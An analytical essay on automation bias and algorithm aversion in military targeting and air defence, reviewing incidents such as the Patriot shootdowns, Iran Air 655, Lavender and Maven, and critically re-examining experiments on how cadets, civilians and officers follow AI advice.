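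The accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire. If Hawley is right, the officer misunderstood what the machine would do with his order, and the safeguard failed because he did not realize he was deciding to shoot. If Central Command is right, three posts treated one another's reports as independent confirmation when the same thing may have misled them all. In neither account did an operator weigh good contrary evidence and still follow the software. However, an Army board concluded that the officer had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight, and it recommended a reprimand. Hawley thinks the board was judging with hindsight, and Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

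The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed out that few of the objects in the sky were hostile. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The units also shot down two friendly aircraft, which was only one per 20,500 sorties but two of the 11 engagements, or 18%. A crew that trusted the system because it almost never misclassified a jet would have badly underestimated the chance that its next target was friendly. The same problem is more extreme in nuclear early warning, because real attacks are even rarer.

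Neither figure is a rate of automation bias. A rate would also have to account for the times the software mislabelled a friendly aircraft and the crew rightly held its fire, and such cases rarely lead to an inquiry. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in the 1991 Gulf War, but no one appears to have counted them.

Hawley also traces how the Army came to trust the automatic mode. Engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance against using that mode. Crews then used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army judged the results a triumph and reduced its crews' training and experience. Kahn and colleagues found that by 2002 official guidance made automatic engagement the default, although Hawley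 had warned about all this in a 1992 paper.

A watch officer who stops recounting vehicles after a run of correct counts has come to trust an automated system through experience. The Army developed a similar trust as an institution and wrote it into its manuals, so recruits learned to trust the system without ever having seen it succeed or fail. The default setting was only part of the problem, since Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target.

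### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. The ship carried Aegis, the Navy's counterpart to Patriot. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), seven minutes and five seconds passed between the ship's first detection of the aircraft and the decision to fire.

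The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. Intelligence reports had warned of an unusual attack around the Fourth of July. Shortly after take-off, an operator queried the aircraft's IFF and received a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code appeared only once, or possibly twice, and the airliner was not transmitting it. The investigators thought it might have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had aimed his query at the airfield and had to move the aim by hand to follow a departing plane. He announced an F-14, and the crew labeled the aircraft as one in the system. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but no one else questioned the label.

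The captain learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired. It kept approaching and did not answer radio warnings. When it was between 15 and 12 miles away, the sailor responsible for tracking information began reporting that it was descending. The readout at his station would have shown it climbing. The officer in charge of air defence also had a readout in front of him, but he passed the report to the captain without checking the readout. He testified that he had no reason to doubt the people who gave him the report. The captain was watching the gunboats on his own display. He gave the order to fire some 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, when the airliner was nine miles away and above 13,000 feet.

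The altitude error cannot be automation bias, because Aegis was right. Technicians who analysed the ship's tapes found that it had recorded a steady climb. The crew believed a colleague who was shouting over the internal circuit, and did not check what he said against an accurate instrument. Because they failed to use the machine, the case is closer to algorithm aversion, although that term implies distrust, and there is no evidence that the officers distrusted the readout. They either failed to look at it or looked and saw what they expected. The investigation's medical advisers proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced that an attack is under way reject information that does not fit. The displays made the mistake easier to make, because the large screens that the senior officers used could not show altitude in real time.

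Later descriptions overstate Aegis's contribution. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeat that the crew rejected a correct identification. Admiral Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. He added that the sensors gave no clear sign that this one was not an F-14. The crew ignored correct altitude data, but Aegis had not produced a correct identification for them to reject.

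The misidentification also involved some over-reliance on the system. The military code was an electronic reading that did not belong to this aircraft, and the crew kept believing it after repeated queries failed to produce it again. Once someone had typed in "F-14", others trusted the label as if the system had produced it. General Crist, the head of Central Command, called it a "positive, authoritative identification", although it had begun as one operator's inference.

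Reading the altitude correctly might not have saved the airliner. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that this information alone would have been decisive, since the captain faced an unidentified aircraft that was heading for his ship and ignoring his warnings. Both men were senior officers of the military whose ship had fired, and both defended the captain's decision given what he had been told.

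### The same technology under Army and Navy rules

The Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot have nearly the same capabilities. Both can identify tracks automatically, propose targets for a person to engage, or fire unless someone intervenes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the two services nevertheless developed different habits for using them. The Army preferred automatic operation because it was faster, and trained its crews with rote drills. The Navy assigns several qualified sailors to identify each air contact, and they can do this by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the IFF equipment may be malfunctioning and places the responsibility on the sailors.

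The difference in practice is well documented, but the evidence that it explains the accidents is weak. The manual appeared three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it is not evidence of what that crew had learned. Under the manual, sailors also had to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct IFF reply came. Similar reasoning led the Patriot crew to fire on the Tornado. Kahn and colleagues also do not report how many tracks each system handled or how many of them were friendly, and without those numbers no one can tell which service's practice was safer.

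Navy practice did not prevent another shootdown in December 2024, a month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison. The Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s in the Red Sea after its crew mistook them for Houthi missiles. It hit one, whose crew ejected and survived, and narrowly missed the other. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's IFF had failed intermittently during the deployment, and the sailors on duty did not know it was not working, so a friendly jet could look like an enemy to them because its reply never reached the screen.

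The Navy's investigators still concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that they considered the incident entirely avoidable. Because contrary evidence was available, automation bias is a more plausible explanation here than in the Tornado case. However, the Houthis had fired missiles at the carrier group that night, and a captain expecting more could misjudge a jet even with little influence from software.

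### The dispute over Lavender

Targeting software classifies people and buildings. Its users usually have more time to decide than air defence crews, whose own lives may be in immediate danger, so a hurried approval is harder to excuse. Israel's military used a system called Lavender in Gaza to search large databases of suspected combatants and recommend targets. Early press reports, beginning with the Israeli magazine +972 in April 2024, described officers who spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation before approving it. If the reports are accurate, those officers could hardly have checked the recommendations.

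Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say it is "likely incorrect" that operators had only seconds to decide. Citing later reporting by Dwoskin, they attribute the outcome to the confidence level that commanders were willing to accept, as set out in Israel's rules of engagement. They make this point in a footnote without examining the evidence, so it does not settle the question.

The two accounts place the failure with different people. In the earlier one, officers were supposed to review the recommendations and did not. In the later one, commanders had set the required confidence level in advance, and the officers applied it. Both could be true, since a commander who has accepted a certain rate of error may see little point in giving his officers more than 20 seconds. Outsiders lack the records needed to choose between the accounts, such as those showing how long officers spent on each case, how many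 recommendations they rejected, and whether the files contained reasons for doubt.

### Maven and the strike on a school in Minab

The American Maven system combines data from many sources and uses machine learning to help staff identify targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research in which a unit of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes, rather than the hours or days it once took.

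Published figures for the pace of the campaign measure different things. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), a legal commentary, cites Central Command's claim that it was generating 1,000 targets an hour. Neither number measures how carefully anyone checked a target. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but if 100 teams were working at once, each could have spent nearly two and a half hours on each of its targets.

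One American strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Death counts differ, and Newsweek reports that about 120 children were killed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). The Lieber Institute commentary says only that outdated data may have been part of the cause. As of 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation.

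Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026).

The causes named in the press would be different kinds of failure. If an old database listed the school as a military building and the staff had nothing that contradicted it, they received bad information, and a purely human targeting cell might have made the same mistake. If someone warned them that the building was a school and they trusted the system's listing over the warning, that would be a strong form of automation bias. If the warning existed but operations moved too fast for it to reach them, the failure was organisational. Minab cannot be treated as an established case of any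 of these until the Pentagon publishes what the staff saw and when.

### Operator bias and organisational rules

Suppose a commander orders officers to approve every target that a system marks with at least 90% confidence, and that the system's confidence is accurate, with 10 of every 100 such targets wrong. If an officer approves all 100, an experimenter would record ten commission errors and might call the officer biased. But the officer followed an order, and may have lacked the time or information to pick out the ten. Training the officer to be more sceptical would save no one unless the order also changed. Raising the threshold to 99% would cut the errors to at most one in every 100 approvals, even if the officer's habits stayed the same.

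The same officer could also be biased. If one of the ten files contained a recent report that the target was a schoolteacher, and the order allowed exceptions, approving the target anyway would be the officer's own failure. Investigators therefore need to know both what the rule permitted and what was on the screen. They know both for the Tornado, and the evidence suggests that the main causes were the rules, the software's criteria and the training. The public record on Lavender and Minab contains too little about what the rules permitted or what the screens showed.

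Kahn and colleagues call a default like the Army's an institutionalised automation bias, and the description has some merit. After 1991 the Army trusted Patriot more than its accuracy in crowded skies warranted, against the advice of its own psychologist. An organisation, like a person, can rely too much on a machine, and the evidence for this is what its leaders knew about the error rate when they wrote the rule. The Army's leaders seem to have believed that Patriot was better than it was. A commander who knows that one target in ten is wrong, and accepts that, has not misjudged the machine, but he can be criticised for how many wrongful deaths he was prepared to cause.

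## Two aircraft-identification experiments: the effects of AI knowledge and military training

Experimenters can choose what people see and whether it contradicts the machine, which investigators of a shootdown cannot do. Two studies used the same short military task, in which people decide whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile and then receive advice that is wrong about half the time. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the task to members of the public in nine countries to test whether people who know more about AI defer to it less. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave it to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with civilians of about the same age. The data support only some of the two papers' conclusions.

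### The task

Participants learn to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practise on five aircraft with no time limit and nothing hidden, and after each answer they find out whether they were right. They then identify ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each. In the first five, they can see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer from a guide. In the last five, one of the three features is completely hidden, so they can't be sure of the answer.

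After each answer, a supposed team member makes a recommendation. Participants read that this adviser is either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that it either "has undergone extensive testing and training" or is still in testing. The wording is otherwise identical. They then see their first answer again and can keep or change it. In about one round in nine, they read instead that their team could not reach them, and the first answer stands.

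A participant might decide that an aircraft is friendly, then get a message that an AI algorithm, still in testing, has identified it as an enemy. She can keep her answer or switch to "enemy", and the main measure in both studies is whether she switches.

The researchers randomly varied the adviser, its level of testing and the correctness of its advice from round to round. An AI with "extensive testing" was therefore right no more often than one still in testing. Participants could not have known this, because the descriptions gave no error rate. The advice was right half the time, which is no better than guessing between two possible answers, so participants would have done just as well on average by ignoring it.

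### How AI background relates to switching

In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, polling firms gave the task to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers. The figures below come from a preprint that Horowitz and Kahn circulated in June 2023. *International Studies Quarterly* published the article in March 2024.

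Horowitz and Kahn expected deference to AI to rise and then fall as people learned more about it. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people with little skill tend to overestimate their ability, and on later work by Sanchez and Dunning, who found that beginners become overconfident after a little experience. They predicted that people who know nothing about AI would be wary of it, and that people who know a little would rely on it too much, because they think they understand it but cannot see its limits. Those who know a lot would rely on it about as much as is warranted.

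To test this, Horowitz and Kahn built an index of AI background, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines a person's knowledge of, familiarity with and experience of AI. They measured knowledge with two quiz questions and familiarity by how much the person had heard or read about AI. Experience covered programming and the use of everyday applications, including whether the person realised that these applications use AI. Familiarity and experience each made up two-fifths of the index. Knowledge made up one-fifth, because the quiz was so hard that only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got both questions right.

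Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the lowest AI background switched after 20% of AI recommendations. The rate peaks at 25% as background rises and falls to 16% at the top of the index. These estimates come from a regression that holds factors such as age, education and practice score constant. Leaving those factors aside, its equation is:

log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289 × background − 1.547 × background²

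Log-odds are a way of writing a probability that rises whenever the probability does. The positive term pushes switching up and the negative squared term pulls it down, and the two balance where 1.289 = 2 × 1.547 × background. That puts the peak at a background of 1.289 / 3.094, or about 0.42. With 20% as the starting point, the equation gives these values:

| AI background | Who has this score | Estimated switching after AI advice |
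|---|---|---|
| 0 | People with the lowest score | 20% |
| 0.22 | The average respondent | 24% |
| 0.42 | Respondents at the fitted peak | 25% |
| 0.86 to 0.90 | The highest-scoring respondents | about 19% |
| 1.0 | No one in the survey | 16% |

The 16% is an extrapolation, because the highest score anyone achieved was 0.86 according to the preprint's summary statistics and 0.90 according to its text. At either score, the estimate is about 19%. Within the range of scores participants achieved, the estimate therefore falls about six percentage points from its peak, not nine.

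The location of the peak is also uncertain. When Horowitz and Kahn plotted the unadjusted average switching rates, the highest rates came at a background score of about 0.22, close to the average respondent's score. The regression places the peak at almost twice that score, partly because it adjusts for other factors and partly because its squared term makes the curve symmetrical around the peak.

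The difference would matter to an army planning a short course on AI. If the peak is at 0.22, the average person is already there, and learning more should reduce switching. If it is at 0.42, the average person is still below it, and a short course might make switching slightly more common. About three-quarters of respondents scored below 0.31, so most of the data are on the rising side of the fitted curve. A rate that rose and then levelled off could also produce a negative squared term. Horowitz and Kahn write of a "leveling off", which is a safer description of their result than a fall.

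Switching rises and then falls with each of the index's three components, but the rise is largest for familiarity. As familiarity increases, switching goes from 19% to 29% and then back to 22%, a bigger swing than for the whole index. The figures are 20%, 25% and 18% for experience, and 22%, 25% and 16% for knowledge. Familiarity mostly reflects having heard about AI, so the largest rise in switching is associated with exposure to the subject more than with understanding it.

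Skill at the task mattered at least as much as AI background. People who got none of the five practice aircraft right switched their answers after more than 25% of AI recommendations, compared with 18% for people who got all five right. Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, but they did not ask people how confident they felt, and the score may instead reflect ability. But when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst, people switched about 24% of the time regardless of their practice score.

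The survey also measured whether people preferred a human or an AI adviser. They preferred the human when both were described as having "extensive testing" and the AI when both were described as still in testing, so neither was preferred in general. The description of testing mattered more to people whose trust in AI was above average.

### Why switching is not automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn's curve plots the switching rate, although they describe it as showing where automation bias occurs. Half of the advice in this experiment was right, and participants who switched from a wrong answer to a right one on an AI's recommendation made no error. The rate also includes the harder rounds, in which participants could not fully check the advice because a feature was hidden, and it counts participants who went against the AI by changing an answer it had just agreed with.

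A low switching rate is equally hard to interpret. Horowitz and Kahn describe people at the bottom of the index, who switched 20% of the time, as averse to algorithms. They describe people with the highest scores achieved, whose estimated rate is about 19%, as balanced. A rate of about 20% therefore cannot by itself show whether people are averse to algorithms or using good judgment.

The preprint's appendix has some evidence about accuracy, which could justify the different labels. It covers switches that either corrected a mistake or replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among people who got fewer than three practice aircraft right, the share of these switches that were improvements rose from about half when AI background was low, roughly what guessing would produce, to nearly 70% when it was high. This supports the idea that people who know more about AI are better at telling its good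 advice from its bad. The support is limited because few respondents had a high background and the measure ignores correct advice that people turned down.

A later experiment casts doubt on the idea that knowing about AI makes people better judges of their work with it. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024) reports that people who used ChatGPT on a task did better than people without it, but overestimated how well they had done. According to Hudson's summary of the research, *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, the most AI-literate users were the most overconfident. This conflicts with Horowitz and Kahn's explanation for their curve, which assumes that overconfidence fades as people learn more about AI. It does not refute the curve itself, because overconfidence in one's own performance is different from deferring to wrong advice.

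### West Point cadets and young civilians

In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets completed the same task. All were taking the academy's compulsory introduction to international relations. The course director emailed 529 cadets and offered bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total for completing the survey. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared these cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The average age in both groups was about 22.

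The researchers set out competing predictions about whether military officers would defer to AI more than civilians. Officers might defer more because speed is an advantage in war and because many officers lack the technical knowledge to recognise an AI's weaknesses. But they might also defer less because West Point teaches all cadets about military technology and its responsible use.

The cadets changed their answers in 14% of the rounds with advice, compared with 23% for the civilians. During practice, the cadets correctly identified an average of 77% of the aircraft, compared with 52% for the civilians. The civilians barely did better than chance, even with unlimited time and nothing hidden. These results undermine the original survey's assumption that a sample of the public would do. Horowitz and Kahn had argued that there was no reason to expect soldiers to perform such a simple task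 differently.

Cadets and civilians also differed in their views of AI, though neither group was consistently more favorable. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report net agreement with each statement, which is the percentage of people who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed. Net agreement that AI is more accurate than humans was minus 6.9 points among cadets and plus 26.6 among civilians. Cadets were also more inclined to call AI dangerous, by 36.2 points to 16.2, but they found it more exciting and less sinister. The two groups had almost the same overall trust scores on an index combining all seven statements, 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for civilians, so those scores alone would not have predicted a difference in behavior.

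The adviser's description affected cadets more than civilians. Cadets switched nearly twice as often after advice from a well-tested source as from a less-tested one (8.5% compared with 4.6%), and whether the source was an AI or a human made little difference. These two figures add up to roughly the cadets' overall switching rate, so they are probably shares of all advised rounds, and the rate within each condition would then be about twice as high. Among civilians, the level of testing made almost no difference.

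Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin see this as a sign that cadets base their confidence on evidence of a system's quality. That would be a good habit when the descriptions of a system are true. In this experiment, the adviser described as well tested was no better than the other, so the cadets were relying on a claim they could not check. An officer with the same habit could be misled by an AI analyst whose test results were out of date or false.

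### What the error rates count

To measure automation bias more directly, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin looked only at the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against the guide. Civilians switched to a wrong recommendation in 143 of 1,592 such rounds (9.0%), compared with 20 of 516 (3.9%) for cadets.

These totals include rounds in which the AI was right and this error was impossible. A second analysis therefore uses only the rounds with wrong AI advice and adjusts for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice score, age and sex. The estimated error rate is 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets. These percentages are about twice as high because the analysis leaves out about half of the rounds, not because the cadets behaved differently.

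Even the higher figures include rounds in which no one could make the error. Someone who had already mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy could not be led into that mistake by an AI that agreed. The relevant rounds are those in which wrong advice contradicted a right first answer. If first answers were as accurate as they had been in practice, and half of the advice was wrong, there were about 414 such rounds for the civilians and 199 for the cadets. That allows a rough estimate for the last row here:

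| Rounds counted | Civilians who followed wrong AI advice | Cadets who followed wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Easier rounds with wrong AI advice, adjusted | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Easier rounds in which wrong AI advice contradicted a right answer, estimated | about 35% | about 10% |

The estimate for civilians would fall to about 26% if their first answers had been right 70% of the time. Even then, the cadets would do much better than the civilians, by a wider margin than in the published comparisons. But the cadets' rate is based on only 20 errors, and the adjusted estimate of 8.3% has a 95% confidence interval from 4.4% to 12.1%.

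The figures for algorithm aversion are much less informative. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that civilians rejected correct advice in 45.1% of rounds and cadets in 44.4%, and they conclude that whatever protects cadets from wrong advice does not make them more willing to accept correct advice. But these figures appear to include participants whose first answer was already correct. The researchers counted advice as followed only when a participant switched to it, so someone who correctly identified an aircraft as friendly, got the same answer from the AI and kept their answer would count as having rejected the advice.

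The arithmetic supports this reading. About 796 of the civilians' 1,592 rounds would have had correct advice, and the paper counts 718 rejections. For all 718 to be real rejections, the civilians' first answers would have had to be wrong about 90% of the time. The cadets' figure is almost the same, with 229 rejections in about 258 rounds with correct advice.

The two percentages are similar mainly because the AI was right about half the time in both groups and most people kept their first answers. They cannot show whether cadets and civilians were equally averse to AI, or support the paper's finding that participants rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. To settle either question, a researcher would have to count only the rounds in which correct advice contradicted the participant's first answer.

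### Whether military training explains the difference

Press coverage attributed the cadets' lower error rate to their education. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) describes West Point's recent emphasis on AI and adds that the effort "seemed to work". Horowitz told the outlet that the study suggests such training could be effective, and that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military today. The paper itself, however, states that it cannot definitively prove that training made the difference.

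The comparison between West Point cadets and civilians was not randomised. The academy selects its students, and they may have been more attentive or more sceptical than the civilians before they enrolled. The cadets were also more likely to be male (72%, compared with 43% of civilians) and to have a background in science or engineering (59%, compared with 36%). The civilians came from nine countries, and the analysis of wrong advice does not adjust for nationality.

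The three years between the surveys may matter more. The civilians answered before ChatGPT existed, while the cadets had been able to use chatbots for two and a half years and see them make confident mistakes. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin reply that the aircraft task does not depend on technical knowledge, and that the average person's understanding of AI may not have changed much. The first point is sound for identifying aircraft, but the experiment also measures how people react to the words "AI algorithm", and those reactions could have changed a great deal. The second point is doubtful for this comparison, because university-educated people under 25 are among the most likely to have started using chatbots. Students at a civilian university in 2025 might have behaved much like the cadets.

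Differences in skill are another possible explanation. A cadet who can see that an aircraft is friendly has a reason to reject an AI's claim that it is hostile. A civilian who only guessed that it was friendly has no such reason, and may sensibly accept the claim if the AI has been extensively tested. The civilian would then have made a commission error without showing much bias.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin adjust for practice scores, which had no significant effect on whether people followed wrong advice. This is only weak evidence against the explanation. Five aircraft make a crude test, and someone who guesses every time will get four or five right about 19% of the time. Skill also has two opposing effects on this measure. Skilled people are better at resisting wrong advice, but they also start with the right answer more often, and wrong advice can lead people astray only when they start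 with the right answer. Suppose a weak participant starts right half the time and gives in to 30% of the wrong advice that contradicts her, while a strong participant starts right 90% of the time and gives in to 17%. Both switch from a right answer to a wrong one in about 15% of the rounds with wrong advice.

Carelessness could also have produced some of the difference. Someone who clicked at random would change half of her answers, whatever the adviser recommended. In rounds where the AI was wrong, she would start with the right answer and switch to the wrong one a quarter of the time, more than the civilians' 18.2%. Some of the civilians, who scored little better than chance during practice, may have answered this way. The cadets probably had more reason to pay attention, since they were doing a military task at their course director's request. Comparing how often each group changed an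 answer that the AI had agreed with would help test this explanation, because attentive people should hardly ever do that.

A fair test of training would randomly assign some cadets to take an AI course this term and others to take it next term, and give both groups the aircraft task between terms. If those who had taken the course made fewer commission errors, without rejecting more of the correct advice that contradicted them, the improvement could be attributed to the course. The existing comparison gives a reason to run that experiment. It also shows that a group of future officers can do this task with few commission errors, though it doesn't establish why.

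### What the cadets imply for the curve

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin connect their result to the earlier survey by arguing that cadets are further along the curve towards good calibration. The cadets' average AI background was 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the civilians. The cadets' average is well past the unadjusted peak of 0.22, but almost exactly at the fitted peak of 0.42, where people should be most likely to switch.

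The scores are not quite comparable, because the later study gave knowledge, familiarity and experience equal weight and added a science degree to the measure of experience. Under the old weights, the cadets' average would be about 0.39, which is still close to the fitted peak. The 2022 regression predicts that cadets would switch slightly more than the civilians, by less than one percentage point, but they switched nine points less. The fitted decline from the peak to the highest score in the survey is only about six points, so the regression would not predict a difference that large even if every cadet had the highest score.

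The later regression supports the same conclusion. AI background had no significant effect on whether people followed wrong advice, and the gap between cadets and civilians was about as large after the adjustments as before. If cadets did better because they knew more about AI, adjusting for that knowledge should have narrowed the gap. Most of the gap is probably due to something else about the cadets or the conditions in which they took the survey.

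This does not refute the curve. The later regression fits a straight line, which can be nearly flat if errors rise with AI background and then fall. It also measures commission errors, where the earlier one measured switching, and it has only 870 observations, compared with 26,214, so it could easily miss an effect of a few points. But the cadet study does not confirm the curve either, and the best evidence that AI background improves judgment remains the small group in the preprint's appendix.

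### What the aircraft task leaves out

Neither experiment could detect omission errors, because participants always answered before the adviser did. A watch officer often looks at an aircraft only after the software has flagged it, so she may never form the independent first judgment that every participant made.

The task was also too short to show how trust develops. People stop checking a machine after it has been right for a long time, but each participant saw only ten aircraft, and the adviser changed from round to round. The experiments therefore measured reactions to an unfamiliar adviser described in one line. Cadets who resist such an adviser might still become complacent after six months with a system that has never been wrong.

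Cadets earned their bonus points for finishing the survey, whether or not their answers were correct, and calling a friendly aircraft hostile put no one in danger. Real danger might make an officer examine the evidence more carefully, or it might leave her too frightened or hurried to do so. The seven-second limit reproduces some of the time pressure of air defence, but not the fear that a Patriot crew felt when a missile seemed to be coming straight at it.

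The cadets were also about 22 years old and had not yet served as officers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin recommend testing sergeants, members of other services, and mid- and late-career officers, who may be more or less prone to either error. Surveys have asked war college officers how much they trust AI, but stated trust predicted behaviour poorly in the aircraft task. Experience does not necessarily help. Professional forecasters relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did and were less accurate as a result, according to an abstract reproduced in Collins's *Algorithm aversion*.

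This task differs most from a decision about war in what people can check. Participants could compare the wings and tail with a guide and, in the easier rounds, establish that the AI was wrong. An official who reads an AI analyst's judgment that a neighbouring state intends to attack has no such guide. The troops and fuel trucks in the photographs may fit both an invasion and a bluff, and the neighbour's leaders may not have decided which it is. Her position is closer to that of participants in the harder rounds, who could not verify the answer. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin left those rounds out of their error rates for that reason. In the nine-country survey, people switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds.

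## How officers and security experts weigh AI-produced intelligence when deciding on force

Participants in the aircraft task only had to identify an object, while an official who reads that a neighbouring state is about to attack has to decide whether to use force. Researchers have put questions more like the official's to American security experts, Israeli military personnel, students at the US war colleges and Australian trainee officers. Most of these people were warier of AI than the literature on automation bias would suggest, and some of the researchers conclude that fears of the bias are exaggerated. But most of the studies either compared AI with human sources or asked people how much they trusted a system. The Australian study is the clearest test of what people do when an AI gives them wrong information.

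### AI analysis and the decision to take military action

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, ran two survey experiments with US national security experts. They described a hypothetical crisis between states, changed a detail for a randomly chosen part of the sample, and compared the answers. Experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. When a rival's weapon accidentally killed American troops, experts thought the accident deserved retaliation more if the weapon used AI than if it involved only human operators.

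The result about intelligence shows which source the experts preferred, but not whether they decided well, because a hypothetical crisis has no outcome to compare their answers with. Holding back would be a mistake if the attack were real, but the right decision if the AI had misclassified an exercise as an attack.

Distrust of AI encourages restraint only when the AI's report is alarming, and can make force more likely when the report is reassuring. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance of an attack and would order a pre-emptive strike if she put the chance above 35%. She then receives a report that estimates the chance at 10%. If human analysts wrote it, she moves halfway toward their estimate, to 30%, and calls off the strike. If an AI wrote the same report, she moves only a quarter of the way, to 40%, and the strike goes ahead.

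Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg conclude from the accident that security experts forgive AI systems less readily than they forgive people. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* describes similar findings among the public, who judged machines more harshly than humans for accidents, especially those that caused physical harm. But an expert could favour retaliation for a different reason. A faulty AI weapon reflects a government's decision to field it, and every copy may have the same fault, whereas a human operator's mistake may be one person's lapse. Retaliating might then be an attempt to make the rival withdraw the weapon. Under either explanation, the experts were less willing to use force when their own side used AI and more willing when the rival did, so the study doesn't support a general claim that AI calms or inflames crises.

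*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Machine Problem* (2025) reports a narrower effect from a simulation with national security decision-makers from across the United States. Participants worried about overstepping and became less assertive when they saw AI tools shaping the main developments in a crisis, but not when AI was absent or gave only limited help to human analysts. How strongly they reacted depended on their training.

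This seems to conflict with Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, whose experts reacted to AI that only analysed intelligence. The two studies may have described different amounts of AI involvement, since an AI that does the analysis takes over more of the work than one that helps analysts. If that explains the conflict, an official's wariness may depend on how the staff describe their work. She might discount a report from an AI analyst but accept the same text from a human analyst who used an AI assistant to draft most of it.

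### Strike approvals by Israeli military personnel

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky used a more realistic setup for *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the project's advance description, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants would assess intelligence about a target that came from either AI or human analysts. They might defer to the AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because of the AI's limitations and uncertainty about who would answer for its errors.

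Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that officers and security experts were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI decision-support system. The difference was greatest when a strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property), and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. A reader commenting on Schneier's (2026) blog post *AI for Military Support*, which reproduces the paper's abstract, says that the extra detail was three points of source data, which appeared in the second experiment.

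The paper calls the difference algorithmic aversion, but it could also arise without any dislike of algorithms. Civilians near a target die whether or not the intelligence about the target is right. An officer who weighs their lives against the military gain should therefore approve a strike only if

chance that the target is genuine × military value of a genuine target > expected civilian harm

A small difference in how reliable an officer thinks human analysts and AI are can change her decision about a strike, depending on how much weight she gives to civilian harm. Suppose she values hitting a genuine target at 100 and thinks that human analysts are right 85% of the time and the AI 80% of the time. If she puts the civilian harm at 40 on the same scale, she needs to be only 40% sure that the target is genuine, so she approves the strike whichever source identified it. If she puts the harm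 at 82, she needs to be 82% sure, so she approves the human analysts' target and rejects the AI's.

The same reasoning can explain why more detail removed the difference. If three intercepts made her 90% sure of the target, she would approve the strike at either level of harm, whichever source the intelligence came from. Her caution about the AI is aversion only if the AI is more accurate than she thinks. Experiments that vary only the source and the amount of detail cannot show whether it is.

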